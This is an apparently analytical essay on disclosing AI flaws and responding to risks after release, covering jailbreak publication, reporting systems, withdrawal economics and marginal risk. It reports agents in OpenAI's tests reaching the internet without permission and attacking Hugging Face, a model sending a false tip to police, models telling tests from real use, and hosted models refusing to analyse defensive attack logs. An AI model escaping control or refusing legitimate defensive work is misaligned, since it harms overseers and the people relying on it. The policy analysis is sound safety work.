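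Cattell and colleagues compare an AI model with a spam filter. Everyone expects a filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use to the developer. A report of a reliable method for getting any email past the filter is much more useful. But some behaviour is unacceptable even once, such as a model giving a patient's records to a stranger.

AI flaws are harder to report than software vulnerabilities, but a deadline is still possible. The finder can report the exact prompts, the model version, and the number of attempts and failures. The developer can then run the same test before and after the fix, and the finder can publish both results. The main obstacle is that outsiders often can't tell which version they are using, as Abraham and Bucknall found in their study of silent updates.

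### When publishing teaches misuse

Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw does little to help attackers in the short term. A typical report describes one part of a multi-part attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw anyway. The team held this view in 2025, before it warned that AI had made exploitation much faster, so the argument is now weaker even for ordinary software.

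It is weaker still for a jailbreak, because the description of the flaw may be text that works as soon as somebody pastes it into a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues note that people already post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. For some flaws, even the evidence is dangerous to handle. If an image model produces child abuse material, a researcher may break the law by keeping the picture or attaching it to a report. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

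Even so, publishing jailbreaks lets developers learn from each other's failures and helps customers decide whether to trust a product with sensitive work. Secrecy also removes much of the pressure to fix the flaw. The best compromise is often to publish what the model did, how frequently, and what kind of technique caused it, but leave out the text that makes the jailbreak work. A trusted outside tester can use the full version to check the developer's figures.

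Project Zero has tried publishing less information sooner. In a trial that began in July 2025 (Willis, 2025), the team announced that a flaw existed within about a week of reporting it to the supplier. It named the supplier and the product, and gave the dates of the report and the deadline. Attackers learned almost nothing from this, since all complicated software has flaws, but customers and companies that build on the product knew to expect a patch.

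A similar notice would suit AI models, especially open ones. A clinic that read "A researcher has reported a way to make this model leak documents, and details will follow on 1 March" could decide whether to keep using the model in the meantime. A notice would be less useful for a dangerous ability, because it might attract people who want to misuse it.

The four differences do not all count equally against deadlines. When a flaw has no fix or the model behaves erratically, success needs a better definition, and when models share a flaw, the response needs a coordinator. Only the danger of teaching misuse can justify withholding details permanently, and this applies mainly when the details work immediately and no one controls the vulnerable copies.

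A 90-day deadline can work for a hosted model. In 2023, researchers at Google and elsewhere found that ChatGPT would output pieces of its training data when asked to repeat a single word forever. They told OpenAI privately and published the attack only after 90 days, as Cattell and colleagues recount. OpenAI ran the service itself, so it could block the attack without asking users to install anything.

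### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues proposed replacing the definition of a vulnerability used in computer security with a broader one. They define a *flaw* as any unexpected behaviour outside the developer's stated intent and scope for a model. This includes bias, for example, which can do a lot of harm without letting anyone break into a system.

Their process would start with a detailed model card, a document in which the developer states the model's purpose and known weaknesses. A user who sees a violation sends in the prompts, the outputs and an explanation of how they contradict the card. The developer checks that the evidence supports the report, then decides whether the behaviour breaks its stated rules. If it rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which can look at confidential data that the developer doesn't want to show the user.

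The panel is the most valuable part, because a company that hosts a model may be the only one able to confirm a flaw. The most obvious weakness is that the developer writes the model card, so a company could declare that its model has no protections and that prompt injection is therefore out of scope. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which requires the card to cover anything that enough people use the model for, even if the developer never intended that use. They planned to try the system at the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference, with model cards, statistical evidence and a panel of judges.

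Longpre and several colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations. *FLARE-AI* is their attempt at a better system, developed with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could deliberately exploit it, and whether it involves child abuse material. Only six fields are compulsory. Researchers can then download the report or send it to several developers, databases and security agencies at once.

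*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar system in which organisations subscribe to the topics that concern them. Meta might receive every report labelled "Llama 3.3", one of its open models, and a government agency every report on cybersecurity. The paper also recommends legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Without it, a researcher may reasonably worry that reporting a jailbreak means admitting she broke the company's terms.

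Developers have adopted parts of these ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic accept security reports through specialist commercial platforms, and Google pays for reports of some attacks on its AI products. But the programmes differ in what they accept. Google's covers three of its four categories of prompt attack and directs complaints about content elsewhere. In 2024, Anthropic launched a separate, invitation-only bounty programme for model safety. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems collect the model's name but not its version or whether the person used the website or the API. Developers say they need these details.

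OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped design *FLARE-AI*, and several of the organisations involved have committed to receiving its reports. That could solve the problem of where to send a flaw, but it doesn't settle when the finder may publish it. Longpre and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers and the parties involved.

From January, Anthropic will normally give the makers of other software 30 days to deal with a serious flaw, but its announcement includes no matching commitment for flaws that other people find in Claude. For hosted models, a fair starting point would be the deadline that the developer sets for others, with extra time if it can show that a fix requires retraining.

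### What happened when nobody used the product

Disclosing a flaw is much simpler before anyone relies on the flawed system. HAWK was a candidate for a US digital signature standard. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers meant it to resist attacks by future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, then found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described the attack in July 2026, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

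Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no systems to patch and criminals could not use the published attack against anyone. Publishing it also spared other people from building products around a weak standard. If banks had already been using a signature scheme with the same weakness, it would have taken months of preparation before the details could be published safely.

A flaw in an unreleased AI model is sometimes just as simple to handle. If testers find that the model obeys hidden text, and the company fixes this before launch, it can publish the full details with the system card. But the developer's staff may already be using the model, as OpenAI's were before the Hugging Face break-in. The same trick may also work on a model that millions of people already use, either an older one from the same company or a competitor's. Before publishing a prerelease finding, a developer should therefore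 try the trick on models that are already public. If it works, the flaw needs the same care as any other in a released product.

### Were Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police told too late?

Disclosure deadlines concern when to tell the public about a flaw. Hugging Face and the police in Philadelphia instead needed a company to tell them what its model had done to them. There was no patch to wait for, and a private warning would not have taught anyone to repeat the attack. The sensible deadline for such warnings is closer to the Cyber Resilience Act's 24 hours than to Project Zero's 90 days, although the Act was probably not written with a research prototype or a stray police tip in mind.

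By that standard, OpenAI did well once it understood what had happened, because it told Hugging Face the same day, 20 July 2026. But the intrusion had happened roughly ten days earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (Tom's Hardware).

Whether OpenAI was late therefore depends on when the deadline should start running. Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers that a customer complaint or media story can count as notice of a problem under the Cyber Resilience Act. On 16 July, Hugging Face publicly described an attack by a swarm of autonomous agents. Some OpenAI staff had known since May that agents in its tests were reaching the internet without permission, so OpenAI had good reason to check its own tests on the day it read the announcement, but it did not start until 19 July.

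Those three or four days mattered less than the weeks before them, because the intrusion had ended on 13 July. But they still left Hugging Face investigating without knowing who the attacker was or what the attack was for. When it asked two of Anthropic's models to analyse the logs, both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. OpenAI could have answered some of Hugging Face's questions directly.

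OpenAI also had an ordinary software vulnerability to disclose. Its agents had escaped through a previously unknown weakness in another supplier's software, and OpenAI reported this to the supplier. The usual practice suits this case well, because the supplier needed the technical details to write a patch and the public did not need them first.

A complicated investigation is a weaker excuse for Anthropic's delay in dealing with the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip. That is less than 90 days, but the comparison is meaningless because the police had no software to repair. They only needed to know that the tip was false, in case a detective acted on it. The published figure doesn't separate the time Anthropic took to notice the tip from any time it then took to tell the police. Slow detection calls for better monitoring of what models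 do on real websites. The norms of vulnerability disclosure wouldn't justify any delay after Anthropic knew, because calling the police would have put nobody at risk.

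## Should release change the response?

In August 2026, OpenAI held up work on Astra because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. Two months earlier, Anthropic had objected to the suspension of Fable 5, partly because nobody had shown it a jailbreak that had led to harm. The companies and the dangers were different, but OpenAI held up work on an unreleased model on weaker evidence than Anthropic wanted before it stopped selling a released one.

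OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company follows Californian and European rules, also treats the two stages differently. If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy it until further measures have reduced the risk enough. If there is a safety incident, OpenAI investigates and, if necessary, acts to "mitigate and contain" it. That could mean withdrawing the model, but OpenAI does not commit to doing so.

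### Reasons for a different response

How fast a company should act on a safety problem depends on who could get hurt today, and whether the model has been released is only a rough guide to that. Release is a reason to act faster because people are already using the model. If it helps criminals break into hospitals, another hospital may lose its records each day the company spends discussing the problem, while a company with an unreleased model can take a month to repeat its tests. But an unreleased model can also put outsiders at risk, as Hugging Face discovered during OpenAI's internal tests.

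Customers also rely on a released model, which is a reason to act more gently. An ambulance service that uses a model to transcribe emergency calls might suffer more from a sudden shutdown than from the model's flaw.

The best reply is that much of this disruption comes from poor preparation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for written procedures for when staff should cut off access or roll a model back, and for exercises to test these procedures before companies adopt them widely. If the ambulance service has already practised switching to an older model, the developer can withdraw the new one with much less disruption.

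Real harm is also better evidence than a test. A test can exaggerate a danger, because a real hospital may have network defences that the testers left out. It can also miss one, and Tse and colleagues warn that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Developers often discover unexpected abilities and tendencies only after deployment, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Some dangers depend on what attackers do. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers put malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025, which no test before launch could have shown.

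This is a good reason to respond more strongly to harm, but not to release itself. A quiet period after launch is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that such a flaw would have a 10% chance of coming to light in any given month. A month without trouble lowers the chance that the model has the flaw only from 20% to about 18%.

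Harsh consequences for prerelease findings may discourage companies from looking for problems. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, notes that developers can have an incentive to understate what a model can do in order to meet regulatory standards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a company could do this by putting little effort into drawing out dangerous abilities, giving outside testers a weaker version, skipping a test or leaving out a key result. The rules reward carelessness if a company that finds a danger can't launch but one that never looked can.

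*AI Debris* (2026) proposes a procedure for reviewing AI systems after they are withdrawn. It points out that incident reporting in aviation works only because reports have some protection from liability. Without similar protection, the procedure might attract only the organisations with the least to hide.

Regulators can protect people who report a fault and still require that the fault be fixed. A pilot who reports a broken instrument may escape punishment, but mechanics still repair the instrument before the next flight. Regulators could also require every developer to run the same tests, so that no company gains by skipping them, and punish companies for hiding results rather than for finding them.

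The same incentive exists after release, because a company that fears a recall has a reason not to monitor its product. Fewer than half of organisations check the AI systems they use for problems such as inaccuracy and misuse, and only 9% of small firms do, according to figures in *The Watchtower Imperative*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Meta was the only developer to commit to looking for new kinds of risk after deployment. Being lenient only about prerelease findings would therefore leave companies with a reason not to look for problems after release.

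### Reasons for a single standard

A model that can plan an attack on a hospital can do so whether its developer finds out before or after release. If the chance of disaster is too high the day before release, it is hard to see how releasing the model could make that chance acceptable.

The best argument for responding differently after release is that the developer's options and their consequences have changed. A doctor may refuse to start a patient on a drug with a dangerous side effect, but gradually reduce the dose for someone who has taken it for years, because stopping suddenly is also dangerous. The doctor considers the side effect equally serious in both cases. A developer could likewise judge a safety problem by the same standard before and after release, but respond to it differently.

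More worryingly, a lower standard after release would reward companies for launching early. Suppose a company suspects that six more weeks of testing will turn up something bad. If a bad result before launch means cancelling the product, but the same result after launch means adding a filter, the company has an incentive to launch first and test later. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues that commercial pressure already leads developers to check whether a model is ready to launch rather than look for as many failures as possible, and leaves less time for hostile testing.

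Launching a flawed model can also hurt a company through refunds, lawsuits and embarrassment like OpenAI's when it had to roll back GPT-4o. These risks discourage some companies. But revenue starts on the first day, while the company faces these consequences only if the flaw comes to light and people can trace the harm to its model.

A company can reduce the temptation by deciding before launch what would justify a withdrawal. OpenAI already records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasons may no longer hold. It also treats the abilities found in a one-time test as a minimum, since people may later get more out of the model. A company could add to this kind of record what it will do if each condition occurs, so that it chooses its response before it has customers to lose.

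### A worked example

A simple calculation can show how far the two sides really disagree. Assume that a measure is worth taking if the expected harm, multiplied by the share of it that the measure prevents, is greater than the cost. The net benefit is then

*p* × *H* × *s* − *c*

where *p* is the probability of harm, *H* is the size of the harm, *s* is the share prevented and *c* is the cost of the measure.

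The numbers below are invented. Suppose people estimate from tests that a model has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 20 units. The last column shows what happens if the model then causes harm and people raise their estimate to an 80% chance of another 100 units.

| Measure | Share prevented | Cost | Net benefit at 20% | Net benefit at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model: hold back the release | 100% | 5 | 15 | 75 |
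| Hosted model: add a safeguard | 60% | 2 | 10 | 46 |
| Hosted model: withdraw it | 95% | 15 | 4 | 61 |
| Open-weight model: help defenders | 30% | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Open-weight model: remove it from download sites | 10% | 1 | 1 | 7 |

At 20%, the company should hold back an unreleased model, but add a safeguard to a hosted one and leave it on sale. The same rule leads to different answers because withdrawing a model that people rely on costs three times as much as holding one back.

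At 80%, withdrawing the hosted model is better than adding a safeguard. Withdrawal becomes the better choice at about 37%, where the extra harm it prevents begins to outweigh its extra cost. If the company could have launched the unreleased model with the same safeguard, holding it back would be better at anything above 7.5%. The same rule therefore requires about five times as much evidence to withdraw a hosted model as to hold back an unreleased one.

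This supports responding differently after release, but it also shows how a company can benefit from launching early. A company whose model carries a 20% risk should hold it back. If the company launches anyway, under the rule it should add a safeguard and keep selling, which exposes the public to 8 units of expected harm that holding the model back would have avoided.

A regulator could ignore the company's losses, since the company brought them on itself. Suppose customers bear 10 of the 15 units of loss from withdrawal and the company bears 5. If the regulator counts only the customers' losses, withdrawal has a net benefit of 9, still slightly less than the safeguard's 10. The regulator would do better to let customers keep the model and fine the company for launching it without proper tests.

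In the example, discovering the danger before launch rather than after it is worth 5 units for a hosted model, because the best available measure nets 15 instead of 10. For an open-weight model, it is worth 12. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore be willing to spend more on testing beforehand.

Waiting for real harm before responding is an especially bad policy for open-weight models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel worry in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the dangers of these models may become clear only after a major misuse. In the example, the stronger evidence raises the value of helping defenders from 3 to 21, but 56 of the 80 units of expected harm remain.

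### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes that whoever pays for the measures also bears all the harm. A real company pays for only part of the harm it causes. If it expects to pay for a tenth, holding back the model saves it 2 units and costs it 5, so it will launch. It would hold the model back voluntarily only if it expected to pay for more than a quarter. A company's own calculation is therefore a poor guide to what is best for everyone else.

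Nobody knows probabilities like 20% with much precision either. If two groups of experts put the risk at 10% and 50%, they disagree about whether to withdraw the hosted model, and averaging their estimates hides this. A brief suspension may then be best, because it is less disruptive than permanent withdrawal and gives the company time to find out which group is right. The table leaves out this option because it treats each decision as final.

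An expected-value calculation also makes a catastrophe look like many small accidents. A 1% chance of 2,000 units of harm has the same expected harm as a 20% chance of 100, but people may reasonably give up more to avoid the first if the damage would be permanent. The example also assumes that withholding the model removes all the danger, which is true only if the company's staff stop using it in ways that could hurt outsiders.

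Developers can also both help defenders and remove a model from download sites. If the two measures work independently, together they prevent 37% of the harm, for a net benefit of 3.4 units, slightly more than helping defenders alone. The most important factor missing from this estimate may be that other companies sell similar models, so an attacker who loses access to one can try another.

### Would attackers simply use a rival's model?

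A company might object that withdrawing its model is pointless because a rival's model can do the same things. The company would be judging only the marginal risk, the danger that its model adds, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for assessing the danger that open-weight models add. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. In early 2024, the paper found little added danger from automated searches for software flaws, but considerable added danger from fake sexual images, because people could adapt open models to produce images of a particular person.

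The method is sensible, but its results can go out of date quickly. The finding about software flaws rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that AI would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Since then, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, has turned known browser flaws into working attacks. Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their framework alone could not settle release decisions, because it does not weigh risks against benefits or cover unforeseen dangers.

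To add the objection to the worked example, suppose half of the harm that a measure would have prevented happens anyway, because attackers switch to a rival's model. At a 20% risk, withdrawing the hosted model then prevents only 9.5 units of expected harm and has drawbacks worth 15, so it is not worth doing. Adding a safeguard still has a net benefit of 4, and holding back a release has a net benefit of 5. At an 80% risk, the net benefit is 23 for withdrawal and 22 for the safeguard. The objection is therefore strong against a measure that has large drawbacks and rests on weak evidence, but much weaker against a measure with small drawbacks or when a model is already hurting people.

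Competing models also make withdrawal less disruptive for customers, who can switch to them. A company that says attackers would quickly find a replacement should hesitate to add that its customers could not manage without the model. Both can be partly true, since an insurer has to retest its whole system before switching, while a criminal only needs a model that works. But the company should consider how competing models reduce both the safety benefit of withdrawal and the harm to customers.

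Attackers may not switch models as easily as the objection assumes. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) sets out three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level. Attackers must know about the rival's dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker who knows about ChatGPT might not realise that an obscure open-weight model is good at hacking, or might lack the hardware to run it.

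The objection mostly fails for accidents. A rival's model may write software just as well without GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users, in which case customers who switch are safer. And if a model might escape its developer's control, a second dangerous model elsewhere adds to the risk instead of replacing it. *Marginal risk is BS*, an online post, makes a similar point with the example of a laboratory that modifies viruses and has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If ten laboratories each ran that risk independently, the chance of at least one pandemic would be almost 10% a month, and the risk from the other nine would not excuse any laboratory's carelessness.

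Companies have nevertheless written the objection into their policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers' safety frameworks compared risk with competitors' models in some way. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

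Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to approve a Risk Report if such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. These conditions make the argument harder to abuse. But companies often lack reliable information about a rival's safeguards, so OpenAI may struggle to confirm that a rival's are weaker.

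The result also depends on what a company compares its model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If five successive models each raise the risk by 3 units, the increase after the fifth is 3 units compared with the fourth model but 15 compared with 2023. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that companies use different baselines and that shifting baselines could hide such a rise. A developer should therefore publish both figures.

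### Who has to wait when a company withholds a model?

Withholding a model keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare the effects on each group. The paper covers the decision to publish weights, but part of its reasoning also applies to withdrawing a hosted model, which takes the tool away from both groups.

The model divides actors into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as governments or organised gangs, can steal weights or find a foreign substitute. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include the many people who maintain software and protect networks, often with little money.

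If a company withholds its model, the chance that a group has found an adequate substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), where λ measures how quickly the group finds one. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who would take about 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who would take about 1.43. After one year, an attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Immediate publication would raise both chances to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender.

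This does not prove that publication is better. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any substitutes, so they gain almost the full benefit of a release, and nobody can take the weights back. The comparison also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than attackers do. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers' capabilities after a year as to defenders'.

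Commey compares four policies for releasing a model: keeping it under controlled access, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it immediately with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal restrictions. Commey adds up the benefits and harms of each policy over time, then counts how often each one is best across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Two further sets of combinations use narrower and wider ranges for the assumptions.

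| Policy | Original ranges | Narrower ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 7.7% | 32.3% |
| Publication with safeguards | 43.6% | Largest share | 33.4% |
| Selected defenders first | 31.3% | Not the largest share | Not the largest share |
| Minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 0.5% | 10.6% |

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges that Commey chose and are not the probabilities that each policy is right. With the wider ranges, controlled access wins almost as often as publication with safeguards. The amount of opportunistic misuse also matters a great deal. With the original ranges, controlled access wins in 2.5% of cases in the quarter with the least misuse and in 38.2% in the quarter with the most.

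The numbers are too uncertain for a company to base its decision on, but they undermine the idea that withholding a model is pointless once somebody else has a similar one. If a hostile government already has a substitute, withholding the model does little to limit that government and may deprive defenders of a tool, but it can still stop many less capable attackers. A company that makes the marginal-risk objection should say which attackers it means.

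Commey's formula also suggests that a short head start may achieve little. Selected defenders benefit only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. Commey assumes that defenders take about five months on average to do this. At that rate, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time, and a 14-day head start, the length of Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3, succeeds about 9% of the time. Real defenders may work faster, especially on an urgent flaw, but the calculation is a good reason to base the length of a delay on how long repairs take.

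Nobody has measured how quickly each group finds a substitute. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That suggests an upper limit on how long a company can expect to keep an ability rare, but it does not show when a particular gang or hospital can use it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running its Kimi K3, so a small hospital may be able to download the weights but not run them.

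Commey recommends that companies name the events that would make them reconsider a release decision, such as the publication of new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, or evidence that people have removed a model's safeguards. The list would be just as useful for a model already on sale. A company might relax a burdensome restriction if a dangerous ability became available everywhere, or keep it longer if defenders failed to deploy a promised repair.

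### The model that Hugging Face could run itself

In July 2026, hosted models refused to analyse the log of a break-in at Hugging Face, so the company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of the usual days. Because GLM-5.2 ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the analysis did not send stolen passwords or other attack data outside the company.

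Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has long supported open models, used the case in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) to argue that open models make cyber defence easier and thus increase safety. He is right that the safeguards failed here, because they blocked a victim with a good reason to ask. Someone who withdraws a capable open model, or asks download sites to remove it, should count the loss to people in Hugging Face's position.

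The case is weaker evidence for publishing every model. An unreleased model with its usual safeguards turned off did most of the damage, so the attack is little evidence of whether safeguards on public services work. Nobody tested the models side by side on the same log, and one incident cannot show how often safeguards block defenders. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and recommended that defenders have a vetted model ready on their own machines before an attack.

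That model does not have to be public. Commey suggests that a national response team or a power company could keep a private copy of a capable model for emergencies. A provider could also offer an emergency mode, in which it relaxes its safeguards for an identified defender, keeps records that are hard to alter and reviews the case afterwards. The provider would need to test whether an attacker could use this mode with a stolen password.

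A private copy works even if the provider is slow to answer or has withdrawn the model, and it keeps sensitive data on the defender's own systems. But the defender has to protect the weights, pay for hardware that may sit idle and check that the model is good enough. For a small charity with no security staff, a hosted emergency service would probably be more useful than a private copy it can't run.

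Both options reduce the losses from withdrawing a hosted model. A company could end public access but keep the model available to vetted defenders, much as Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group. In the worked example, suppose this reduced the loss from withdrawal from 15 to 8 units and the share of harm prevented from 95% to 90%. At a 20% risk, withdrawal would then have a net benefit of 10 units, the same as adding a safeguard. The company could then end public access without waiting for someone to get hurt.
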